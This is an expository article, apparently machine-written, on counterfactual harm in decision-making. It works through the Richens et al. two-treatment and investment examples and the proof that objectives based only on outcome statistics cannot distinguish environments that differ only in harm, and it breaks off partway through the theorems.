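# Why objectives computed from outcome statistics cannot tell apart environments that differ only in harm

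## Potential outcomes, causal models and a measure of harm

People choosing between actions, or programming a machine to choose, usually compare the results each action tends to bring, such as the share of patients who survive or the money an investment returns. Counterfactual harm instead measures how much worse off an action leaves people than they would have been had the agent acted otherwise, for example had a doctor left them untreated. Two actions can bring the same mix of results and still differ in counterfactual harm, because the good results can go to different people. The study of counterfactual harm draws on statistics, where researchers since the 1920s have compared what happened with what would have happened, and on moral philosophy, where the most common account of harm uses the same comparison.

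Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so its survival rate is also 80%.

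A hospital that recorded only survival would find no difference between the two treatments. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 dies of the disease and would have died without the drug. Some of those who die after treatment 2 are killed by the drug and would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues write that doctors "systematically favour treatment 1" for this reason. They offer no survey to support this, but their argument requires only that a patient or a doctor could care about the difference. They then ask whether a given decision rule can take it into account.

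### Potential outcomes

To state the difference exactly, we need a way to write down what would have happened to a patient, and statisticians use potential outcomes for this. Let Y = 1 if a patient survives and Y = 0 if the patient dies. Each patient has three potential outcomes: Y_0 without treatment, Y_1 under treatment 1 and Y_2 under treatment 2. Only one of them actually occurs. Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923 and Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974, according to the history in Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*.

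The notation assumes consistency, meaning that a patient who receives treatment a has the outcome Y_a. This requires a well-defined treatment, and Wang and colleagues give obesity as a classic case of a "treatment" that is not well defined. The notation also assumes no interference, meaning that one patient's outcome does not depend on what other patients receive. Vaccines violate this assumption, since a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Neither assumption is a problem for the imaginary disease.

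When a patient takes treatment 2 and dies, we observe Y_2 = 0 but can never observe that patient's Y_0 or Y_1. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a missing-data problem in which every individual lacks at least one entry. A randomised trial solves part of this problem. Outcomes among patients randomly assigned to no treatment show how often Y_0 equals 1 in the population, and outcomes in the other arms do the same for Y_1 and Y_2. The trial therefore gives the distribution of each potential outcome separately, with survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80%.

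The joint distribution of potential outcomes describes how Y_0 and Y_2 are related in the same patient. As *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) makes clear, statisticians assume that both outcomes exist before anyone acts and that they have a joint distribution, but no one can ever draw a sample from it.

When there are two actions and two possible results, *What's the Harm?* (2022) sorts patients into four groups. Treatment makes no difference to patients who would survive either way or die either way. It benefits those who would die untreated but survive treated, and harms those who would survive untreated but die treated. A trial measures how many patients survive with and without treatment, but not how many belong to each group. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients survive untreated and 80 survive with a drug. These totals are the same whether the drug saved 30 and killed none,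 saved 40 and killed 10, or saved 50 and killed 20.

### A causal model of the patients

Deciding between such stories requires an account of why each patient responds as they do, and a structural causal model is a formal version of that account. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables the model is meant to explain; a function for each explained variable, which computes its value from background variables and other explained variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once a patient's background values are fixed, the functions determine everything else, including what would happen under actions that nobody took.

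Richens and colleagues build such a model for their example. Three hidden factors, perhaps genetic, determine how a patient responds:

- Robustness to the disease, which half of all patients have (probability 0.5).
- Resistance to treatment 1 (probability 0.4).
- Allergy to treatment 2 (probability 0.2).

Untreated patients survive if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 survive if they are robust or are not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic. Richens and colleagues also assume that the three factors are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the proportion of patients in each of the eight possible types.

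| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24 | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
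| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | lives | lives |

Treatment 1 fails only in patients who lack robustness and are resistant, so its survival rate is P(Y_1 = 1) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Treatment 2 fails only in allergic patients, so its survival rate is P(Y_2 = 1) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The table also shows how often each treatment causes harm. No row has a patient who lives untreated and dies under treatment 1, because any patient who dies under treatment 1 is not robust and would have died untreated too, so P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0) = 0. The patients who live untreated and die under treatment 2 are those who are both robust and allergic. They occupy two rows, which account for 4 and 6 in every hundred patients, so P(Y_0 = 1, Y_2 = 0) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

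Treatment 1's harm of zero follows from the survival rules, whatever the probabilities of the factors, but treatment 2's harm of 0.1 depends on Richens and colleagues' assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy (40% of them, to keep the total at 20%), treatment 2 would still save 80% and half of untreated patients would still survive, but the harm would be 0.2. If only patients without robustness had it, the harm would be zero. The description "cures 80% and kills 20%" therefore doesn't determine how many of the people killed would have lived without treatment. The example only needs the harm to be above zero, so any overlap between robust and allergic patients is enough.

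### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues give an everyday example of each. At the level of seeing, we might ask what a symptom tells us about the disease. At the level of doing, we ask what an intervention would do, such as whether taking aspirin will stop a headache. At the level of imagining, we ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

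For the imaginary disease, an example of a question about seeing is what share of the patients recorded as receiving treatment 2 survived. This share may not match the drug's survival rate across all patients. If doctors could identify allergic patients and gave them a different treatment, the recorded share would be above 80%.

One question about doing is what share of people would survive if everyone received treatment 2. To answer it from a structural causal model, we replace the function that normally determines who gets which treatment with the constant "treatment 2", leave the other functions alone, and compute survival over the whole population, which gives 80%. A well-run trial gives the same number without any model.

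A question about imagining concerns an individual to whom something has already happened, for example whether a patient who took treatment 2 and died would have lived untreated. We first use her death to infer her hidden factors. She was certainly allergic. Allergy and robustness are independent in the model, so the probability that she was robust stays at 0.5. We then change the action to no treatment, holding her factors fixed. Untreated patients live if and only if they are robust, so she would have lived with probability 0.5. The same steps give a probability of zero for a patient who died after treatment 1, because that patient was certainly not robust.

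Wang and colleagues borrow an example to illustrate the difference between doing and imagining. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is no better or worse than guessing tails, so choosing one over the other has no effect on average. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you the $10,000. Each guess wins half the time, and exactly one of them wins on any given flip. The second fact is a property of the joint distribution of the two outcomes and can't be derived from the two win rates.

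Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, turn this into a general test. Quantities that depend only on the separate distributions of potential outcomes, such as average treatment effects, belong to the level of intervention, and randomisation is enough to determine them. If a quantity depends on the joint distribution, as does the share of patients whom a treatment harms (one of their examples), it belongs to the counterfactual level and randomisation alone does not determine it. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe counterfactual distributions as spanning several "parallel worlds". P(Y_0 = 1, Y_2 = 0) fits this description because it refers to one patient in a world with the drug and a world without it.

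The gap between levels extends beyond the contrived disease example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense), information from one level leaves some questions at higher levels undetermined. There are exceptions. For example, if every patient who takes a drug survives, the survival rate alone shows that the drug killed nobody.

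### Defining harm and benefit

So far "harm" has meant a death that would not otherwise have occurred. Richens and colleagues generalise this using the counterfactual comparative account from philosophy. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. Carlson (2018) gives the same wording as a standard formulation. The account has rivals and many critics. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, identified five serious objections and answered them. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, in an abstract printed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), called counterfactual accounts dominant and announced a new argument against them.

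"Had the agent not performed it" doesn't specify what the agent does instead, so Richens and colleagues measure harm against an explicit default action. The natural default is no treatment or a placebo when assessing a drug's harm, and whatever standard practice requires when assessing negligence. The choice of default can change the verdict. Suppose that clinical guidelines call for treatment 1, a doctor does nothing, and the patient dies. If the default is no treatment, the doctor has done no harm, because doing nothing is compared with itself. If the default is treatment 1, the probability that it would have saved the patient is 0.6, because a patient who died untreated was not robust but had a 60% chance of responding to the drug. Richens and colleagues give no general procedure for picking the default. They regard it as part of the question, just as a claim about a drug's effectiveness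 is always relative to some comparison treatment.

The formulas need a little notation. Let a be the action taken, d the default action, and x the context, meaning everything relevant about the situation that the action cannot influence, such as the patient's medical history. U(a, x, y) is the utility to the affected person, a number for how well off she is when action a in context x leads to outcome y. The harm of an action that has led to outcome y is

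h(a, x, y) = Σ_y′ P(Y_d = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

and the benefit is

b(a, x, y) = Σ_y′ P(Y_d = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(d, x, y′)}.

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced for the same individual, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. (For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.) For harm, each term is the amount by which the individual would have been better off under y′, or zero if she would not have been. Taking the maximum with zero separates harm from benefit. Without it, the benefit to a patient the drug saved would offset the harm to a patient it killed, and the formula would give an ordinary average effect.

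Before acting, nobody knows which y will occur, so the expected harm averages over the outcomes of the action:

E[h | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y),

and likewise for the expected benefit. This expected harm is the quantity that bears on decisions, and the term counterfactual harm, without further qualification, refers to it.

When survival is all that matters, U equals y, and the formulas reduce to the probabilities already in the table. One patient in five dies after treatment 2, and each death carries a harm of 0.5, the chance that the patient would have lived untreated, so expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. One in five also dies after treatment 1, but the harm of each death is zero. Expected benefit is the probability that a patient survives with treatment and would have died without it. For treatment 1 that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the patients who are neither robust nor resistant.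 For treatment 2 it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the patients who are neither robust nor allergic. Treatment 2 saves more patients from the disease than treatment 1 does, but it also kills some who would have lived untreated, so the overall survival rates are equal.

### Expected utility as benefit minus harm

That levelling-out is an instance of a theorem. For any action a and default action d,

E[U | a, x] − E[U | d, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

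In words, the gain in expected utility over the default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

The proof takes a few lines. For one individual, let D = U(a, x, Y_a) − U(d, x, Y_d), the amount by which the action leaves her better off than the default would have. Her benefit is max{0, D} and her harm is max{0, −D}. Whatever number D is,

max{0, D} − max{0, −D} = D,

because for a positive D the harm is zero and the benefit is D, while for a negative D the benefit is zero and subtracting the harm −D gives back D. Now average both sides over all individuals in context x, using the joint distribution of Y_a and Y_d. The left side becomes E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]. The right side is the average of a difference, which equals the difference of the averages:

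E[U(a, x, Y_a) | x] − E[U(d, x, Y_d) | x].

Richens and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, as randomisation would ensure. These averages are then the expected utilities E[U | a, x] and E[U | d, x], which completes the proof.

The average of the difference splits into two averages, one involving only Y_a and the other only Y_d, so it can be computed from the separate distributions without the joint distribution. Benefit and harm each depend on how the two outcomes are paired within the same person, but their difference does not. When outcomes are binary and utility is survival, the theorem reduces to a formula in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023): the probability of harm equals the probability of benefit minus the average effect of treatment. A trial measures the average effect, so it determines how much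 the probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm, but not the size of either.

In the example, either treatment raises survival from 0.5 to 0.8. This gain of 0.3 equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

An agent who maximises expected utility, with survival as the utility, therefore scores both treatments at 0.8 and has no reason to prefer either. More generally, Richens and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to an action's expected benefit and expected harm leaves its expected utility unchanged, so the agent will accept any additional harm that comes with an equal additional benefit. Giving treatment 2 instead of treatment 1 adds 0.1 to both. They also argue that using another objective computed from outcome statistics does not, in general, solve the problem.

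Harm also has no effect on the maximiser's choice when the treatments' survival rates differ. If the allergy affected 19% of patients instead of 20%, survival under treatment 2 would rise to 81%. The maximiser would then give treatment 2 to everyone, although between nine and ten of every hundred patients would die from it when they would have survived without treatment.

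## What makes an objective factual

A hospital that dislikes this result could maximise something other than expected survival. It could count some deaths as worse than others, refuse drugs whose failure rate exceeds a limit, or have a machine learn from doctors' ratings what a good decision looks like. Whether any of this helps depends on what information the new objective uses. Richens and colleagues define a factual objective as the expected value of a fixed function J(a, x, y), which assigns a number to each combination of action, context and outcome. An agent with such an objective picks the action that maximises

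E[J | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) × J(a, x, y).

The designer chooses J, and the environment determines the probabilities. Setting J equal to the patient's utility gives expected utility. J can also be a cost function or the cumulative reward used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps. J can be any function, even one unrelated to what the patient wants, but it must stay the same when the environment changes.

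### Objectives that are not averages

Some familiar objectives don't fit this formula. For example, an investor might maximise the expected return minus λ times the variance of the return, where λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Depending on the environment, an investment might pay a sure $0, a sure $100, or one of the two on the flip of a fair coin. The sure payments have no variance, so they score 0 and 100. The coin flip has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so it scores 50 − 2,500λ. With a fixed J, the coin flip would have to score 50, the average of the other two, so no fixed J can reproduce the variance penalty in every environment.

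The argument still applies to the variance penalty, because it relies on a weaker condition than the definition. The objective must take the same value in two environments whenever every action has the same P(y | a, x) in both. Anything we can compute from those distributions meets this condition, including variances, average treatment effects, and quantiles such as the survival time that 90% of patients exceed. So does a rule that maximises average survival among drugs with serious side effects in at most 2% of patients. From here on, "factual objective" means any objective that meets this weaker condition.

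In finance, a risk measure with this property is called law-invariant. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) defines a law-invariant measure as one that assigns the same risk to any two random quantities with the same distribution, and describes many natural risk measures as law-invariant. Value at risk, for example, is the negative of a quantile of the distribution of gains and losses. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), a study of cautious reinforcement learning, notes that every risk metric it discusses is law-invariant. A hospital that switched from average survival to one of these measures would give more weight to bad outcomes, but it would still have no information about which deaths the treatment caused.

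### A utility that depends on the causal model

Richens and colleagues propose a different objective, the harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y; M) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y; M).

Here h is the harm defined earlier, M is the structural causal model of the environment, and λ is now the agent's harm aversion. A death after treatment 2 shows why M has to appear in the formula. The harm of that death is 0.5 if allergy and robustness are independent, 1 if only robust patients have the allergy, and 0 if only non-robust patients have it. The action, the outcome and all the survival rates are the same in each case, but V is −0.5λ, −λ and 0 respectively.

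Since expected utility equals the default's expected utility plus benefit minus harm, the expected value of V is

E[V | a, x] = E[U | d, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x].

The agent therefore accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If the allergy affects only 19% of patients, treatment 2 scores 0.81 − 0.095λ, and the agent prefers treatment 1 only when λ exceeds about 0.105.

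An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less counterfactual harm. When λ is positive, that alternative has a higher expected V, so an agent that maximises V never takes a strictly harmful action in any environment. This holds only if the agent has the right causal model, and an AI system would have to use the model it had learned. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that outsiders can infer only approximately how much harm such a system believes it is causing.

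An objective can also contain a harm penalty and still be factual. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a multiple of the harm rate from each recorded outcome, then run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted data. The harm rate is the share of people in a given state who would do worse under the action than under a reference action. It depends on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which they obtain by assuming a copula, a formula that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The copula requires a correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes, and the data can't determine ρ.

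Fixing the copula and ρ by convention makes the objective factual, because the penalty then depends only on the separate distributions. The simplest convention is to treat the two potential outcomes as independent. In the two-treatment example, this gives both treatments a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is correct for treatment 2, but treatment 1 actually has zero harm. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ to show how much the results depend on the assumption, but choosing the right value would still require causal knowledge from elsewhere.

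### Penalising a named action

J may depend on the action, so a designer who knows that treatment 2 is harmful can write this into the objective. For example, J could equal 1 for survival, −0.5 for a death after treatment 2, and 0 for any other death. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The agent chooses treatment 1, and its objective is factual.

These scores equal those of the harm-penalised utility with λ = 1. A designer who fully understands a single environment can work out the harm for every combination of action, context and outcome and build it into J, so a factual objective can avoid harm in that environment. Richens and colleagues raise this possibility and ask whether one J can work in every environment.

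The −0.5 penalty was right only for the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the patient population changes so that the allergy affects only people without robustness, though still 20% of patients overall. The correct penalty would then be zero, but J would still score treatment 2 at 0.7. Retraining the agent on new data wouldn't help, because the survival rates and J would be unchanged.

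Better records would help somewhat. If the hospital recorded causes of death, J could penalise deaths from allergic reactions under any treatment. If a manufacturing change made treatment 1 cause fatal allergic reactions in place of some deaths from disease, the agent would respond correctly. This objective is also factual, because the cause of death is part of the outcome. But a record of allergic deaths doesn't show how many of those patients were robust, so the objective would take the same value whether the harm of treatment 2 was 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

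### The assistant paradox

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to compare harm aversion with ordinary risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment and its return by any K from 0 to 20. It can also make a trade that adds $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and refund her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

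| Action | Mean return ($) | Standard deviation ($) | Expected harm ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Scale up (K above 1) | 100K | 100K | 8.33(K − 1) |
| Scale down (K below 1) | 100K | 100K | 108.33(1 − K) |
| Make the trade | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 50.7 |

An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

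A variance-averse assistant maximises the mean minus λ times the variance. Scaling scores 100K − 10,000λK², which is highest at K = 1/(200λ), where the score is 1/(4λ). For λ below 0.00025, this K would exceed the limit, so the assistant picks K = 20. The trade scores 110 − 10,000λ and cancelling scores 80. The trade beats cancelling only if λ is below 0.0030, and the best scaling only if λ is above about 0.0032. No λ meets both conditions, so this assistant never makes the trade, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever happens.

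It instead scales the investment up by a factor of at least 1.6 when λ is below 0.003125, and cancels it when λ is higher. With these numbers it never merely reduces the investment, although Richens and colleagues write that it will "reduce or even cancel" it. The best scaling factor K is below 1 only when λ exceeds 0.005, and cancelling scores higher at those values.

The assistant rejects the trade because the penalty counts the trade's full variance of 10,000, even though Alice would bear the same variance if the assistant did nothing. Harm depends on how the trade compares with the default in each possible state of the market, and the difference is always a gain of $10.

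The harm figures for scaling down and cancelling differ from those in the paper's appendix. Scaling down costs Alice (1 − K)Y whenever her return Y would have been positive, so the expected harm is (1 − K) times the average of max{0, Y}. For this normal distribution, that average is 84.13 + 24.20 = 108.33. The appendix has 59.94, apparently because it subtracts the 24.20 instead of adding it. That is too low, because expected harm is never smaller than the drop in expected return, 100(1 − K). A similar sign error makes the appendix's formula for cancelling give 30.7 instead of 50.7.

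Neither correction changes the harm-averse assistant's decision. Scaling down and cancelling both have a lower mean return and more harm than the trade, so the assistant prefers the trade to either of them for every positive harm aversion λ. The only other option it might choose is K = 20, which has a mean return of $2,000 and an expected harm of 8.33 × 19, or about $158. The assistant prefers the trade to K = 20 once λ exceeds about 11.9. At λ = 10, it would still multiply Alice's investment by twenty, so harm aversion does not replace ordinary caution about risk.

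The paradox also depends on the numbers. If the trade added more than $11.25, a variance-averse assistant would make it for some values of λ. Other factual objectives make it even at $10. Suppose the assistant maximises the expected return but may not choose an action with more than a 15% chance of a negative return. Alice's return is negative with probability 15.9%, and multiplying it by any positive K leaves that probability unchanged. The trade lowers it to 13.6%, so the assistant makes the trade. The example therefore reveals a fault in variance penalties, and not yet in factual objectives as a class. (It does apply to objectives in the original narrow sense, because for normal returns the fixed function J = −exp(−2λy) ranks the options exactly as the variance penalty does.)

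A small change to the trade exposes a problem that all factual objectives share. Suppose the assistant sells Alice's investment and buys an unrelated one, whose return is also normal with a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $100. Every factual objective gives this swap the same value as the original trade. But the swap leaves Alice worse off than she would have been 47% of the time, with an expected harm of about $52. Li and colleagues give a formula for the harm rate that shows how much depends on the assumed correlation:

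harm rate = Φ((r′ − r)/s), where s² = σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the action, and r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action. The formula gives 47%, the value for the swap, when ρ = 0 and 24% when ρ = 0.99. It falls to zero, the correct value for the original trade, only as ρ approaches 1.

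### Rewards learned from human feedback

Designers often learn J from data instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's responses, a reward model learns a score that predicts their choices, and further training pushes the system towards responses with higher scores. For a language model, the prompt is the context and the response is the action. The usual reward model's score depends only on these two. (Papers in this field write y for the response, but here y is what happens afterwards.) Such a score is factual in an extreme way, because the trained model gives the same response to the same prompt the same score even if following its advice starts to kill people.

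Raters can judge advice better when they see its outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on purchases, such as which television to buy. When raters judged a conversation as soon as it ended, training raised their satisfaction, but the customers' true utility, which depended on whether the purchase met their needs and on its price, fell below zero. When raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, true utility rose above zero. A language model played the raters in most of the experiments, but showing outcomes also gave better results in a study with human participants. Ratings made after seeing the outcome reflect the action, the context and the outcome, as the function J does. To judge harm as well, raters would need to know how the same customer would have fared otherwise.

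Several recent papers describe preference learning in causal terms, but their counterfactual questions concern the rater or the text rather than what would have happened to the person affected. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats a rater's choices as potential outcomes, meaning that each rater has a preference for every possible pair of responses, but we observe it only for the pairs the rater saw. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to make a response's score independent of irrelevant features such as its length.

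*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on preferences alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. Neither of these limits on preference data causes the difficulty with harm. A single doctor who ranks treatments by harm-penalised utility has no cycles in her preferences, and a fixed score of action, context and outcome can still go wrong when the environment changes.

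People may also judge a decision by comparing it with the alternatives. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has collected more reward, because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash hasn't happened yet, but the paper suggests that most people would probably prefer the second. It explains this preference by regret, which measures how far a decision falls short of the best available one. Regret refers to actions that nobody took, but it can still be factual, because it compares the expected results of different actions without considering how one individual would have fared under both. It also depends on how the environment works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it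 for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when designers treat a score learned from such judgements as a reward.

Suppose the raters are doctors who know more than the recorded outcome. They can tell from a dead patient's chart whether she was robust, and they subtract 1 from their rating whenever a treatment killed someone who would have lived without it. A reward model that receives only the treatment and the outcome can't reproduce the individual ratings, so it learns their average. For deaths after treatment 2, the average penalty is 0.5, because half of those patients were robust. The reward model has then learned the harm-penalised utility for the environment in which the doctors rated, even though it contains no causal model. If the allergy later spreads only among patients who aren't robust, the model will still subtract 0.5, just like the J that the designer wrote by hand.

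Fresh ratings could correct this. Richens and colleagues describe an AI health assistant whose reward includes feedback from the patient and from clinicians, who penalise harmful actions by comparing them with standard treatment rules. They conclude that some change in the environment will make the assistant's best policy strictly harmful, even after retraining. This holds if the feedback always scores action, context and outcome by the same rule. But if the clinicians study the new environment, discover which patients have the allergy and change their ratings accordingly, J changes with the causal model, and the procedure as a whole is no longer factual. Survival rates under each treatment are the same as before, so the clinicians could not discover this from those rates. If they based new ratings only on those rates, the objective would again be factual, however often the designers retrained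 the reward model.

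## The argument that no factual objective separates the two environments

Clinicians who study charts can learn which patients a drug killed, but an agent that has only survival rates cannot. In each of two imaginary worlds, half of untreated patients survive, and either of two drugs raises survival to 80%. For each drug, these rates do not determine h, the share of patients who would survive only if untreated. Once we choose h, the rates determine the sizes of all four groups: patients who would survive either way, only if treated, only if untreated, or neither way.

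| | Lives with the drug | Dies with the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | 0.5 − h | h | 0.5 |
| Dies untreated | 0.3 + h | 0.2 − h | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No group can have a negative size, so h must lie between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range fits the survival rates. If patients care only about survival and the default action is no treatment, h is also the drug's expected counterfactual harm.

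World A is the example from Richens and colleagues, with its hidden robustness, resistance and allergy. In it, drug 1 has h = 0 and drug 2 has h = 0.1. In world B, drug 1 has h = 0.1 and drug 2 has h = 0. We can build world B without a new causal model by switching the labels on the bottles in world A.

| Action | Survival in both worlds | Harm in world A | Harm in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
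| Drug 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Drug 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

### The same choice in both worlds

Suppose an agent must give one of the two drugs and chooses by a factual objective. Each drug has the same outcome distribution in world A as in world B, so the objective scores it the same in both worlds, and the agent makes the same choice. Choosing drug 1 is strictly harmful in world B, where drug 2 saves as many patients and kills none who would have lived untreated. Choosing drug 2 is strictly harmful in world A, where the drugs' roles are reversed.

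The objective may also score the drugs equally, as average survival does, so the agent needs another way to choose. A fixed rule, such as taking the drug with the lower number, picks the same drug in both worlds and so fails in one of them. A coin flip gives the worse drug to half the patients in each world. Richens and colleagues call a policy strictly harmful if it gives any positive probability to a strictly harmful action, and an objective strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it is strictly harmful. An objective that ties the two drugs is therefore strictly harmful in both worlds. The agent could break the tie correctly if it knew which drug causes the allergy, but its decision would then depend on more than the factual objective.

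An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility chooses drug 1 in world A and drug 2 in world B if it has the right causal model of each. If it moves from A to B with its model unchanged, it keeps giving drug 1, as a factual agent might, and it cannot detect the mistake from survival rates, however much data it collects. Its advantage over a factual agent comes entirely from the information its causal model adds to the outcome statistics.

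### Moving harm while the statistics stay fixed

The example has only two drugs and a yes-or-no outcome. Richens and colleagues use three lemmas to build a result for any utility function and any default action.

By Lemma 1, any set of outcome statistics can come from an environment in which the potential outcomes are independent of one another. We can construct one by giving each patient a sealed envelope for every possible action. Each envelope contains an outcome drawn independently from the distribution we want for that action, and the patient gets the outcome in the envelope for the action taken. The potential outcomes are then independent and the statistics match. In this environment, the two drugs again each have a harm of 0.1. Real patients are unlikely to work this way, but the argument only needs a starting environment that exists for any statistics.

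In Lemma 2, Richens and colleagues start from this independent environment and change the harm of one action without changing the outcome statistics of any action or the harm of the others. They add a number φ to the share of each of the two groups that fare alike with and without the drug, and subtract φ from the share of each of the other two.

| | Lives with the drug | Dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
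| Lives untreated | 0.4 + φ | 0.1 − φ |
| Dies untreated | 0.4 − φ | 0.1 + φ |

Every row and column contains one +φ and one −φ, so the totals don't change. Each value of φ gives a different coupling, meaning a joint distribution that agrees with the given separate distributions. The harm h is 0.1 − φ, and φ can range from −0.1 to 0.1, so h has the same range as before. Setting φ = 0.1 for drug 1 alone produces world A, and setting it to 0.1 for drug 2 alone produces world B.

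For other utility functions, Richens and colleagues concentrate each action's outcomes on its best and worst possibilities, which again gives a two-by-two table. Let Δ_ij be the harm to a patient who would have had outcome i under the default and gets outcome j under the action, where 1 is the best outcome for that action and 0 the worst. Moving φ then changes the expected harm by

φ × (Δ_00 + Δ_11 − Δ_10 − Δ_01).

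The paper gives the bracket as positive, but it is negative, because the proof shows that Δ_01 is zero and that Δ_00 + Δ_11 is less than Δ_10. In the drug example, Δ_10 is 1 and the other three are 0, so the bracket equals −1 and a positive φ lowers harm, as the table shows. The error only swaps which environment is called more harmful, and the proof still holds because it requires only that a more harmful and a less harmful environment both exist.

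Lemma 2 assumes what Richens and colleagues call outcome dependence. This means that, for any two of the actions concerned, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient's preferences would violate this if, for example, the patient preferred dying with treatment to surviving without it. One action would then be better than another whatever the outcomes, and there would be nothing to learn from data. The outcomes must also be uncertain. If everyone survived with a drug, two cells of its table would be zero and φ could not vary.

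Lemma 3 is that the default action has zero expected harm in every environment, because the definition compares it with itself.

### From the lemmas to the theorems

Theorem 2 in the paper shows that harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when harm aversion is positive. An objective can therefore meet this standard in every environment, so the failures in the next two theorems don't occur because the standard is impossible to meet.

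Theorem 3 concerns an agent that maximises the patient's own expected utility. Richens and colleagues restrict it to the default and one other action, and choose outcome distributions that give both the same expected utility. Under Lemma 1's independent outcomes, the other action is strictly harmful because it causes some harm and the default causes none, yet the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose a drug leaves survival at 50%, the same as no treatment. With independent outcomes, it saves 25 patients in every hundred and kills another 25 who would have lived. An agent that considers only survival has no reason to withhold it. The restriction to two actions matters because if a third action always gave a better outcome than either, the agent would choose that one and harm nobody.

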